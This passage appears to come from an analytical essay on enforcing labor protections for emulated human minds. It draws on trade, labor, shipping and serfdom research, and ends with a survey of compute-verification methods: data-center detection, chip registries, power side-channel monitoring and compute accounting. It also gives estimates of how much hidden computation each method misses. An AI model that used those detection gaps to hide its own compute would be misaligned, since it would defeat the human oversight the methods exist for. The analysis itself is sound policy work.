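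German carmakers then brought the standard to Europe. Half of the cars Germany exported to the United States went to California, so by the 1980s these firms had already paid for cleaner engines. They did not want to compete at home with dirtier imports, so they joined German environmentalists in lobbying for strict limits across the European Community. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) draws from Vogel's account three conditions for a standard to spread this way. The strict market has to make up a large share of exporters' sales, it needs a strong domestic lobby for the rule, and the rule should concern the product itself.

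*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the European Union exports its rules without asking other countries to cooperate. In Bradford's theory, a jurisdiction can do this only if it has a large market, regulators able to enforce its rules, and a political preference for strict ones. The rules must also target something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, and firms must find it too costly to divide production between strict and lax versions.

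A rule for buyers of emulated labor would meet the condition about mobility quite well, since the local firms that need contracts drafted mostly stay where they are. The problem is that employers can easily divide production. A carmaker needs a second production line to build a second kind of car, but an employer can start two copies from one file, give one sixteen hours of rest, and delete the other after its shift.

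### Product standards and process standards

Exhaust limits are product standards because an inspector can measure a car's exhaust at the border without knowing anything about the factory. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports evidence that developing countries adopt stricter exhaust limits when they export cars to strict markets. A process standard governs how something is made, and inspecting the product may not show whether the maker followed it.

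Some production processes leave traces in the product, such as isotopes in cotton that can show roughly where it grew. A buyer might be able to tell from a legal brief's style which clan wrote it, but not whether the writer had been threatened or what happened to the writer afterwards. The brief might even be better if the employer used a rested copy and then deleted that copy.

Process standards are also harder to defend under trade law. According to Greenhill and colleagues, world trade rules let countries refuse goods made by prison labor but generally not goods made in violation of other labor rights. Officials suspect that such bans are disguised protection for local industry. They would have reason to suspect the same of a ban on uncertified legal work if its main supporters were human lawyers.

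Process standards do sometimes spread across borders. Greenhill and colleagues cite earlier work by Prakash and Matthew Potoski, which found that firms adopt ISO 14001, a standard for managing environmental impact, more often in countries whose customers have adopted it. This usually happens because buyers make suppliers prove how they work, which shifts the burden of proof to the suppliers, who have the information.

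### Do exporters adopt their customers' labor rights?

Greenhill and colleagues tested this for union rights in 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Their index counts the same 37 kinds of violation as the one in Davies and Vadlamannati's draft, but scores laws and practices separately. For each exporter, they averaged the scores of its customer countries, weighted by how much each bought. In 2002 Egypt scored 12.5 out of 28.5 for its laws, while its customers, led by the United States, Italy and Britain, averaged 23.1.

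When the customers' average was one point higher, the exporter's laws scored about 0.29 points higher three years later. Its practices scored 0.13 points higher, but the effect on practices was too weak to distinguish from zero after one or two years. The total amount of trade made no clear difference to laws or practices. Davies and Vadlamannati found that competition weakened enforcement more than law. Together, the two studies suggest that countries under both pressures will have good laws but enforce them badly.

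The result for laws is less certain because it comes mainly from comparing countries. When the researchers looked only at changes within each country, the link was statistically significant only if they left out national income and population. Countries whose customers respect labor rights may therefore have better laws for some other reason.

Trade agreements with enforceable human rights conditions were associated with labor laws that scored about 0.9 points higher a year or two later, but not with better practices. Membership in agreements with unenforceable conditions was associated with worse practices a year later, perhaps because abusive governments are willing to sign them.

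Cambodia is the most encouraging case that Greenhill and colleagues describe. From 1999 to 2004, the United States let Cambodia sell it more textiles and clothing in return for enforcing Cambodia's own labor laws. Monitors from the International Labour Organization checked the factories. Compliance was incomplete but fairly good, and several American buyers increased their orders. Cambodia earned 80 percent of its export income from this industry, so it had an unusually strong reason to cooperate.

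### Factories in Bangladesh after 2013

Buyers can also act without their governments. The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than a thousand people. European clothing brands then formed the Accord, a legally binding agreement to inspect their suppliers' buildings and get them repaired. American brands formed the Alliance, which had similar aims but weaker commitments. Bangladesh also raised the minimum wage for garment workers, so the Accord's effect is hard to isolate.

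In *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) estimated the combined effect of all these responses by comparing garment workers with other workers, in the main exporting districts and elsewhere, before and after the collapse. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, enough to move a typical worker to about the 79th percentile if conditions are normally distributed. The measure of conditions covers such things as sick leave, written contracts, injuries and harassment, as Nagashima (2024) explains in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?* Wages rose by about 10 percent.

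The wage result depends on the comparison group. An earlier draft, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, compared garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries and found that women's wages had fallen by 20 to 25 percent three years after the collapse. Conditions improved in both versions, by 0.45 standard deviations in the draft.

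The disaster and the activism that followed may have left Bangladesh with fewer garment jobs. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, estimate that the country had a third fewer garment factories by 2016 than it would otherwise have had, and 28 percent fewer garment jobs by 2017. The 2020 draft reports no noticeable fall in total garment employment. Both could be right, because the industry had been growing by 15.5 percent a year and the missing jobs may be ones that factories never created.

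Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, ran an experiment with 29 clothing buyers and 84 of their suppliers in Bangladesh. In half of the factories, chosen at random, the buyers enforced a local law requiring safety committees. Safety improved slightly, with no measurable harm to wages, jobs or productivity. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied. Boudreau's partner was the Alliance, according to J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*, so the experiment provides little evidence about the stricter Accord.

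Buyers who monitor their suppliers have often achieved less than this. Distelhorst and Locke's *Does Compliance Pay* describes research that found major labor violations continuing under private monitoring. One reason, according to Greenhill and colleagues, is that a factory that hires and pays its own auditor will tend to choose a lenient one.

The rise in wages is the result least likely to carry over to emulations. Nagashima suggests that a few large employers had been holding wages below the competitive level, so they could afford improvements. Free copying would remove that margin, so buyers would have to pay more.

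### Ships that choose their own law

The country where an owner registers a ship, known as its flag state, sets most of the rules on board. An owner can therefore change those rules by registering the ship in another country, even if its route stays the same. Many countries register ships for foreign owners, often with low taxes and few restrictions on hiring, and unions call these registrations flags of convenience. A Greek owner can register a ship in Liberia, hire a Filipino crew, and never send the ship to either country.

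The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, in force since 2013, limits what owners can gain by doing this. It guarantees seafarers a written employment agreement, monthly pay, a paid journey home at the end of their contract, and normally at least ten hours of rest in any 24. Countries with more than 90 percent of the world's shipping tonnage have ratified it. The flag state certifies that a ship complies, but officials in any member's port can inspect the ship and detain it for serious violations.

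The convention also tells members to treat ships from non-member states no more favorably than ships from member states. A flag state therefore cannot exempt its ships from the standard in members' ports by refusing to join. Because those ships arrive without the certificate that would normally satisfy an inspector, they can expect a fuller inspection.

Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives results for ports in Europe and Canada. In 2025 officials made 16,474 inspections, detained ships in 688 of them (4.18 percent), and banned 19 ships from the region. These figures cover fire safety and pollution as well as labor. They also overstate the problem in the fleet as a whole, because inspectors choose riskier ships more often. Detention rates vary enormously by flag:

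| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

Unions count the Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama among the flags of convenience, yet all three are on the Paris MoU's White List of good performers. Only ships under White List flags can be rated low-risk and so face fewer inspections. Panama would have lost its place with about 30 more detentions. A large register that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to turn away bad ships, which probably end up under flags such as Cameroon's.

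The most useful figure for labor alone comes from a three-month campaign in late 2024, when inspectors focused on crews' wages and employment agreements. They detained 30 of 3,863 ships on these grounds, or 0.78 percent. The Paris MoU considers this a good level of compliance. That seems fair, although an inspector who reads contracts and payslips for a few hours may miss problems that the crew has been told to keep quiet about.

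Port inspection also misses ships that stay out of port. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' waters without stopping, and of others that sail under false flags. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that by June 2026 fraudulent registrations had become common enough for members to start preparing joint guidance. The overall detention rate has risen for two years running in the Paris MoU region, while Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* shows a falling rate from a record 35,546 inspections.

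Shipping shows that standards need not collapse when flag states compete, but this depends on ships and their crews coming to ports where inspectors can board. An emulation that drafts contracts abroad never arrives anywhere that the buyer's country could inspect its working conditions.

### Who has to prove forced labor?

Import bans on forced labor deal with the same problem, since the workers are outside the country that receives the goods. The United States has banned these imports since the Tariff Act of 1930, although until 2016 it exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. Customs officers can hold a shipment on reasonable suspicion, and the importer then has to show that it is admissible.

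The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, involved forced labor. The importer can overcome this only with clear and convincing evidence that no forced labor was used, or by showing that the goods have no connection with the region or the listed companies.

The European Union adopted its own ban in 2024. It covers products from anywhere, including the Union itself, but applies only from December 2027. European authorities will have to prove that forced labor was involved, though they may decide on the facts they have if a company refuses to cooperate.

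The choice between these rules would matter a great deal for emulated labor. Suppose 1,000 foreign firms sell legal briefs, 800 that treat their workers well and 200 that mistreat them. If officials must prove mistreatment and can do so in one case in ten, they exclude 20 bad firms and admit 180. If suppliers must instead prove good treatment, perhaps 70 percent of the good firms can produce the evidence and 5 percent of the bad ones can fake it. That would admit only 10 bad firms but exclude 240 good ones.

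| Who must prove their case | Good firms admitted | Bad firms admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 800 | 180 |
| Suppliers | 560 | 10 |

Putting the burden of proof on suppliers seems the better rule where officials can rarely prove anything. It could be hard on emulations who run small firms and cannot afford certification, so a government might pay for theirs. Both bans were written for goods, which customs officers can hold at a port. For a brief sent by email, the obligation would have to fall on the local customer who pays for it.

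### Certified emulated labor

Certified hardware could make the evidence easier to collect. The machine would record each worker's running time, speed and rest, and whether the employer made a final save, then attach a signed summary to the finished work. The buyer's jurisdiction could then accept work with a valid summary and legally presume that all other emulated work was made without the required protections. This would still require a way to check that the machine's record was true.

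The law should apply the same standards to work wherever it was done, as the convention on seafarers does. A jurisdiction would then gain nothing in the certified market by refusing to pass protections, and an employer there could still sell to that market by using certified machines. Buyers or a common fund should pay the certifiers, to avoid the conflict of interest that arises when factories pay their own auditors.

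Such a rule avoids most of the loss that a local labor law would cause. In the earlier example, a jurisdiction that imposed the 30 percent reserve only on its own employers lost 95 percent of its sales. If a law instead requires the reserve for all work that local customers buy, foreign suppliers have to charge the higher price too. With prices up 35 percent and an elasticity of 0.5, sales in that market fall by about 14 percent.

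However, local firms that have to buy certified work would pay more than their foreign rivals. A carmaker could avoid the cost of certified design work by having the whole car designed and built abroad. To prevent this, the law would have to cover emulated work used to make other products, as the American ban covers goods made partly with forced labor. A single car might then need records from thousands of copies at dozens of suppliers.

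### When would an employer comply everywhere?

The rule protects workers who serve the certified market. It protects others only if employers find it easier to treat everyone the same. Suppose an employer sells Q hours of short-lived copies' work a month, and a share m of its customers require certification. Protection adds c units to the cost of each hour. Certified customers cover this and leave a profit of g units an hour, while other customers pay a price that just covers the cost of unprotected work. Keeping two separate operations costs F units a month. The employer's monthly profit is then:

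comply everywhere = g × m × Q − c × (1 − m) × Q

run two operations = g × m × Q − F

leave the certified market = 0

The next table uses invented values for Q (a million hours), g (0.10 units), and F (20,000 units). The values of c come from the earlier comparison of what good treatment costs.

| Protection | c | Leaves if m is below | Runs two operations if m is | Complies everywhere if m is above |
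|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final save | 0.01 | 9% | never | 9% |
| 17 minutes of idling per shift | 0.04 | 20% | 20–50% | 50% |
| 30 percent reserve | 0.43 | 20% | 20–95% | 95% |
| Sixteen hours' rest | 2.00 | 20% | 20–99% | 99% |

A California effect is therefore plausible for the final save, because the save costs this employer less than keeping two sets of machines and records. It is very unlikely for generous rest, because almost any group of uncertified customers is worth a separate operation. The effect is also less likely at larger employers. One a hundred times larger, with the same fixed cost of separation, would run two operations even for the final save unless certified customers bought at least 98 percent of its work.

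The law could forbid this by certifying only employers who protect all their workers. An employer with these costs would then comply if m was above 9 percent for the final save, 29 percent for the idling, 81 percent for the reserve and 95 percent for the long rest. Below those shares it would leave, and firms that sold only certified work could take its place. But an owner could get around the rule by keeping a separate company for each market. The rule would therefore have to cover all companies with a common owner, and it would fail wherever owners could hide the common ownership.

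Without such a rule, the number of protected workers depends on how much the certified market buys. If it accounts for 40 percent of world demand and the reserve cuts its purchases by 14 percent, about 34 percent of the original hours would be protected, much more than one jurisdiction could protect through its own employers. The 60 percent sold outside the certified market would continue as before, leaving most workers unprotected.

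The certified market may also shrink. If it starts with 60 percent of world demand and its economy grows 10 percent more slowly than the rest, it will have about 40 percent after 12 doublings. In an economy that doubles monthly, the employer in the table would at first give all its workers the 17 minutes, but within a year only those whose customers still insisted would get them. To keep the standard in force elsewhere, a certified market would have to recruit new members about as fast as its share declined. Suppliers that had already paid for certified machines might help, for the same reason that German carmakers once lobbied for Californian limits.

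## When would it pay to hide workers from the law?

An employer could also stay in the certified market and keep a second set of machines hidden from inspectors. Hanson thinks high wages would make this very tempting. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, his post on Overcoming Bias, an emulation costs $10 a year, but a minimum wage or a limit on copying has pushed the going wage up to $100. Anyone who secretly copies a worker and forces the copy to do the job gains $90 a year. Hanson doubts that anyone could reliably find such captives without continually inspecting every object that might contain a computer. He considers it far more robust to let wages fall to near subsistence, where slavery would save very little.

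In the 2006 debate, he had described a milder case in which the hidden workers are willing. Running an emulation costs $1 a year, the legal wage is $100 a year, and an emulation called John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Obeying the law would cost Smith $1 million a year. Running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies presumably wouldn't complain. Because of such temptations, he doubted that a law could hold wages above ten times their unregulated level. In this example, that limit would be about $10 a year.

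In Hanson and Hughes, Hughes replied that slavery, tax evasion and illegal pay already exist, and that the answer is to strengthen the state. He admitted he broke the speed limit every day on his way to work and had received only two tickets in ten years. He said automatic tracking could cheaply catch nearly every speeder, and voters would then have to decide which speed limit they really wanted. His record implies roughly a 20 percent chance of a ticket each year, which evidently did not deter him. Deterrence depends on the size of the fine as well as the chance of paying it.

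### How large must the penalty be?

A penalty deters an employer who cares only about money if:

penalty > (legal wage − running cost − cost of hiding) ÷ yearly chance of detection

With Hanson's figures, an employer gains $90 a year from each hidden worker. If hiding costs nothing and the chance of detection is 1 percent a year, the penalty in the year of discovery must exceed $9,000 per hidden worker to make hiding unprofitable. The same threshold applies if discovery ends the scheme, because the employer would first collect the $90 a year for an average of 100 years.

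| Legal wage | Yearly gain from hiding a worker | Penalty needed at 1% detection | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | $1 | $100 | $10 | $2 |
| $20 | $10 | $1,000 | $100 | $20 |
| $100 | $90 | $9,000 | $900 | $180 |

The same condition gives the highest wage that a government can enforce:

highest wage = running cost + cost of hiding + chance of detection × penalty

Hanson's tenfold ceiling is therefore a guess about enforcement. In Smith's case, with free hiding and a 1 percent chance of detection, a penalty of $900 per worker supports a wage of $10, and a penalty of $9,900 supports a wage of $100. If the chance of detection were 20 percent, a penalty of $495 would support the $100 wage.

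Other protections create a similar but smaller temptation. A hidden machine that runs short-lived copies without a break saves 0.01 units an hour by skipping the final save, 0.43 by skipping the 30 percent reserve, and 2.00 by skipping sixteen hours' rest. If the chance of detection is 1 percent, deterring these violations would take penalties equal to 1, 43 and 200 years of running cost, compared with 900 years for evading Hanson's $100 wage. Hiding a machine probably adds more than 1 percent to its cost, so hardly anyone would do it just to avoid the final save.

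The law would also have to base penalties on the amount of work done, because inspections happen in calendar time, however fast a worker runs. If $10 pays for a year at human speed, a captive running a thousand times faster earns its owner $90,000 in a calendar year. The penalty for that one worker would have to exceed $9 million.

### Firms that cannot pay and captives who cannot complain

Suppose a firm has $1 million and the fine is just over $9,000 for each hidden worker. After about 111 workers, the fine exceeds everything the firm owns, so hiding more workers puts no more of its money at risk. If it hides 10,000, it gains $900,000 a year against an expected loss of $10,000. Fines alone would deter it only if the chance of detection reached 90 percent. Such a firm has a reason to hide either no workers or a great many.

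A government could reduce this problem by making the firm's owners, landlords and customers liable too. Customers are probably the most useful targets, since some of them have money and a business in the jurisdiction. But customers would need some way to know that their supplier was hiding workers, or the fines would mostly fall on people who had unknowingly chosen the wrong supplier.

Members of a large hidden workforce might expose it if they could communicate with outsiders. If each of 1,000 captives had one chance in 1,000 of getting a message out in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 percent, and a penalty of about $142 per captive would be enough to deter the owner. This assumes the captives' chances are independent, but exact copies on the same system might all fail for the same reason. An owner could also cut every outside connection and return each captive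 to an earlier state every hour, so that no escape plan lasted. The chance of detection would then fall to the chance that inspectors found the captives unaided.

Smith's copies are different because they could complain but prefer not to. A reward might change their minds. If the law gave half of a $9,900 fine to the copy who reported him, that copy could pay for 4,950 years of running time. Smith would have to trust all 10,000 of them to refuse the reward. If they did, and he treated them well, his offense would be closer to undercutting than to slavery.

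Even a penalty large enough to deter most employers would do little for workers held captive by the rest. If inspectors found 1 percent of these workers each year, they would find only about 2 percent in two years, which is as long as Hanson expects the emulation era to last.

### Does scarce labor lead to serfdom?

Hanson's post takes its historical argument from the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 2006 that serfdom had withered in Europe by 1300, when land was scarce and free workers were cheap. Serfdom appeared in Russia mainly in the sixteenth century, after gunpowder had made the steppe safe to settle and labor had become scarce. The idea comes from the economist Evsey Domar. Angry Bear's *The Brute Economics of Slavery* (2012) came to Domar's paper through Krugman.

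Domar (1969) explains in *The Causes of Slavery* that the Russian state needed a large army it could not afford to pay, so it gave its soldiers land to live off. But land was so plentiful that a peasant could earn nearly as much working alone as a landowner could get from employing him, which left almost nothing for rent. Landowners competed for peasants until the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two can.

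In his account, an owner motivated by profit frees a slave only if:

extra output of a free worker > free worker's wage − cost of keeping a slave

In Hanson's example, a free emulation paid $100 would have to produce over $90 a year more than a captive, while one paid $11 would need to produce only $1 more. Domar thought owning people would become pointless once population growth had pushed wages down to subsistence.

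Domar also pointed out cases that do not fit his theory. Labor became scarce in England after the Black Death of 1348, but serfdom did not return. He could only suggest that landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants would have wanted the survivors to be free to move. The American North had plenty of land but never used slaves in large numbers. He wrote that free land was neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom, because so much depended on the government.

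Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, offer a theoretical explanation for the mixed record. Scarce labor raises the price of what coerced workers produce, which makes coercion more profitable, as Domar thought, but it also raises what the workers could earn if they escaped, which makes coercion less profitable. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. They also cite earlier research finding that European colonizers were more likely to set up coercive institutions where population was dense, the opposite of Domar's pattern.

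Their model implies, awkwardly for Hanson, that employers coerce workers more when those workers have worse alternatives. An employer in the model rewards success and uses threats to keep the reward small. Workers with worse alternatives will accept harder work, so they succeed more often, which gives the employer more rewards to save on. The alternatives also get worse as coercion spreads. Each unit of average coercion reduces the value of escape by one unit if a runaway has an even chance of ending up with another coercive employer, and by nine units if the chance is nine in ten.

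The best test of Domar's idea comes from Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) found no clear pattern in earlier comparisons between countries, and argued that differences in political institutions would hide one. They therefore compared villages under the same institutions, using the 11,336 villages with complete enough records out of 11,873 in a 1757 tax register. The average village owed its landlord 27 days of human labor a week. Landlords controlled movement, so serfs could not distort the comparison by leaving the villages with the heaviest duties. For 5,199 villages, the researchers also used records from 1654 to help isolate the effect of land on coercion.

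Villages with more land per household did owe more forced labor. Where land was scarcest, 10 percent more land per household raised the labor owed by just under 4 percent, but the effect shrank to zero in the few villages with the most land. The effect was at least two and a half times as large when the researchers also counted the work of draft animals. They suggest this is because landlords could more easily check whether animals had turned up. An owner of emulations could check almost everything, so high wages might encourage coercion more strongly than they did in Bohemia.

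About 16 percent of the villages owed no forced labor, usually because of privileges granted when they were founded. According to Klein and colleagues, villages could resist a new duty much better than an increase in an old one. This supports giving emulations their basic rights before anyone starts to profit from denying them.

A hidden captive fits Domar's theory better than many serfs did. Domar's landowners needed a government to stop peasants from leaving, but a thief needs only a computer with no outside connection. A captive who cannot escape gains nothing from high wages elsewhere, so only one of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's two effects remains, the one that encourages coercion. Hanson is probably right that higher wages would make hidden slavery worse.

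### What low wages would not prevent

Firms would still be tempted to hide workers at competitive wages. In the earlier examples, a free short-lived copy's work sells for 1.21 units an hour, and a stolen copy costs 1.00 to run. If the chance of detection were 1 percent, the penalty would still have to equal 21 years of running cost to deter this. However low the wage, a firm entering the trade could also save 50,000 units, or nearly six years of running cost, by stealing one worker instead of training its own.

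Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect coercion to be less common where workers have to invest in skills useful only to their current employer, because workers learn less if better skills bring more coercion. This gives trained emulations little protection, since someone who steals one gets the skills it learned while free. Their model also implies that a market in slaves makes slaves worse off, because it moves them to more productive employers, who coerce them more. A market in stolen emulations could sell copies of the same worker to all of those employers at once.

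Some owners would want a captive for reasons other than cheap labor. A fraudster needs workers who cannot report the fraud, and may not care whether honest workers cost $11 or $100. Someone who enjoys cruelty needs only the $10 it costs to run a victim. Domar noted that slavery might survive even when free workers earned subsistence wages, because owning slaves brought prestige or because a slave was more reliable than a hired worker. If Caplan is right that fear gets more work out of captives, the free worker's extra output in Domar's condition is negative, and slavery is profitable even when free workers earn only their running cost.

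Low wages could also make it harder for legally free workers to leave a bad employer. In the original wage example, a week spent looking for a new job would use up 70 days' savings, and many emulations would also start out in debt. Russian peasants owed money to their landlords too, but Domar doubted that debt alone had held them, because if it had, the government would not have needed to forbid them to move. An emulation's lender has more power than those landlords did, because it can switch off the machine the emulation runs on. For these workers, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's result about poor alternatives is a serious objection to letting wages fall.

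Hanson's argument is strong against a tenfold wage enforced by rare inspections and small fines. It is much weaker against a modest wage floor, and it hardly applies to the final save. The tax-funded income considered earlier might answer both concerns. In that example, a payment of 12 units a day lowered the wage from 2.21 units an hour to 1.21. An employer who replaced such a worker with a captive who never rested would then save 0.21 units an hour instead of 1.21, and the payment would still cover half the running cost of a free worker who left. As before, the government would have to limit the number of claimants. It would also have to pay only workers whom officials could speak to in private, because otherwise owners would register their captives and collect the money themselves.

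## Can anyone check how a mind is treated inside a private computer?

Officials can speak in private only to workers they know about. To protect an emulation on someone else's machine, an inspector has to answer four questions:

1. Where is the hardware that could run a mind?
2. Is it running one?
3. Whose mind is it, and how many copies are there?
4. How does the owner treat them?

An inspector has to answer four questions. Each answer depends on the one before and requires a closer look. Computers take up space and use electricity, so the inspector can search for them from outside. To tell whether a computer is running an emulation or a weather forecast, the inspector has to measure its activity. Counting copies is harder, because two copies at human speed use as much computing as one at double speed. A frightened worker may also use as much computing as a contented one, so the inspector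 can learn how it is treated only by looking inside the emulation. If inspectors answered each question correctly 80 percent of the time, they would catch only about 41 percent of mistreated workers.

### Why inspect private machines?

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Their main reason is that someone could create, imprison, mistreat or murder a mind inside such a machine without anyone outside noticing. They suggest something like child protective services. They add that once most people and most economic activity are inside computers, laws on wages, workplace safety, gambling and drugs may have to apply there too. An advanced AI might also create conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". The law might therefore have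 to restrict what some minds think.

Child protection services often learn of abuse from teachers, doctors and neighbors, but a captive emulation may never meet anyone except its owner. To find abuse, inspectors would have to search many innocent people's computers.

### Finding the hardware

Most of the relevant research concerns AI. Governments may one day agree to limit the training of powerful AI systems, and researchers are working out how they could check each other's compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how easily inspectors could find data centers of different sizes, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 AI chip:

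| Size in H100 chips | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

A program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Even data centers with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if their owners deliberately hid them.

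Governments could track the chips instead, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to give every chip a physical identifier and list it in an international registry. The proposals still need research to show they would work, and owners might have to modify or replace their existing chips.

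A chip could also prove roughly where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that would answer signals from servers around the world. Because signals take time to travel through optical fiber, a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than 200 kilometers from the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart conclude that this method probably needs chips with better security, whereas inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately.

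### How much hardware does one mind need?

Nobody knows how much computing a human emulation would need, because nobody knows how much biological detail it would have to include. The next table uses invented values that cover a wide range, with one kilowatt per chip as in the figures above.

| Chips needed at human speed | Power at human speed | Chips needed at a thousandth of human speed |
|---|---|---|
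| 10 | 10 kW | Part of one |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 100 |

An owner could hide an emulation in one container by running it slowly, even if it needed 100,000 chips to run at human speed, as long as the machines in the container could store the whole model. A captive running that slowly would get very little work done.

Competition with human wages limits how much hardware an emulated worker can use. An emulation can't undercut a human lawyer who earns $50 an hour unless it costs less than that to run. If a chip costs $2 an hour, including power, the emulation can use at most 25 chips, and one container can hold at least four such workers. Hanson's example on Overcoming Bias, in which an emulation costs $10 a year, implies far less hardware. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, $10 pays for a continuous supply of about 11 watts, roughly what an LED light bulb uses. A container could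 then hold almost 9,000 minds. So once emulated workers were cheap enough to compete with humans, a search from outside would miss single captives and might miss thousands held in one place.

Tracking AI chips might not reveal emulations on private computers either. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialized AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. If an emulation could run on a home computer, a registry of AI chips would not cover that computer.

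### What is the machine doing?

Once inspectors have found a machine, they can measure the electricity it uses. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From these recordings they could tell with 97 percent accuracy whether the chip was training an AI model, using one, or doing something else, even for models that were new to their software. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a whole data center, but uses modeled rather than measured power.

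Gargiulo and Kulp's software learns from examples, and nobody can supply a recording of a human emulation at work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method that avoids this problem, using one H200 chip. The method starts with recordings of the operator's declared work and flags anything that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches of forbidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a data center with 1,000 chips would produce over 100 false alarms an hour. If the operator corrupted the original recordings, the method could miss forbidden work without any sign of failure.

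Such a monitor might catch an owner who claimed to be running weather forecasts but was secretly running emulations. It would be much less useful against an employer who openly ran emulated workers, since a captive copy would probably look just like the declared ones.

Power use also puts only a loose limit on how much work a machine is doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power meter alone could not rule out. The result was between 0.41 and 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. (It can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) Under the most favorable restrictions, the figure fell to 0.059. In a data center with 10,000 chips, that is still 590 chips' worth of hidden work, enough for 23 workers who need 25 chips each.

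### Counting the copies

Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers could keep a record of everything their chips do, a practice called compute accounting. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the recorded work on computers that both sides trusted, then add up the chip hours that the recorded work accounted for. The data center would pass if the remaining hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

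This test would be too lenient for emulated labor. A data center with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours a day. If its records account for 99 percent of them, the remaining 240 are far too few to train a powerful AI system, but they could run a captive emulation that needs 25 chips for almost ten hours.

Rerunning the work could also do harm. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. An inspector who reran an hour in which an owner had tortured a worker would put another copy through the torture. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on records made at the time.

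*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making such records trustworthy by putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could sign statements about the chip's activity. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret information, including the signing key, and could permanently disable the chip. This design could provide the signed summaries that buyers of certified emulated labor would need. But an owner might be able to destroy a worker by breaking open the enclosure, so every worker would need a recent copy stored elsewhere.

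Scher and Thiergart write that keeping track of every copy of an AI model is difficult, and one approach they find promising is to stop the model's file from leaving the data center. Doing this with an emulation would prevent kidnapping, but it would also stop the worker from moving to a better employer. To allow such moves, the hardware would have to release the file when the worker asked to go, and someone would have to confirm that the request was genuine.

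*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent kinds of check: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. It considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and warns that smaller ones could go undetected because they fall within the sensors' margins of error. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but they work only if the owner needs accomplices, and someone holding a single emulation captive may not need any.

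| Method | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Where the hardware is | Possible now |
| Satellite images | Where the hardware is | Tested, unreliable below 10 MW |
| Chip registry and location checks | Where the hardware is | Proposed |
| Power sensors | What kind of work a chip is doing | Tested on single chips |
| Usage records checked by rerunning | Which programs ran, and for how long | Proposed |
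| Sealed enclosures with signed records | Which copies ran, and on what terms | Proposed |

### From computation to welfare

Researchers designed these methods to check computation, and that is enough for some labor protections. A machine can count hours, rest, copies and final saves, but it has no simple way to measure fear or pain. A ban on torture is therefore probably the hardest protection to check.

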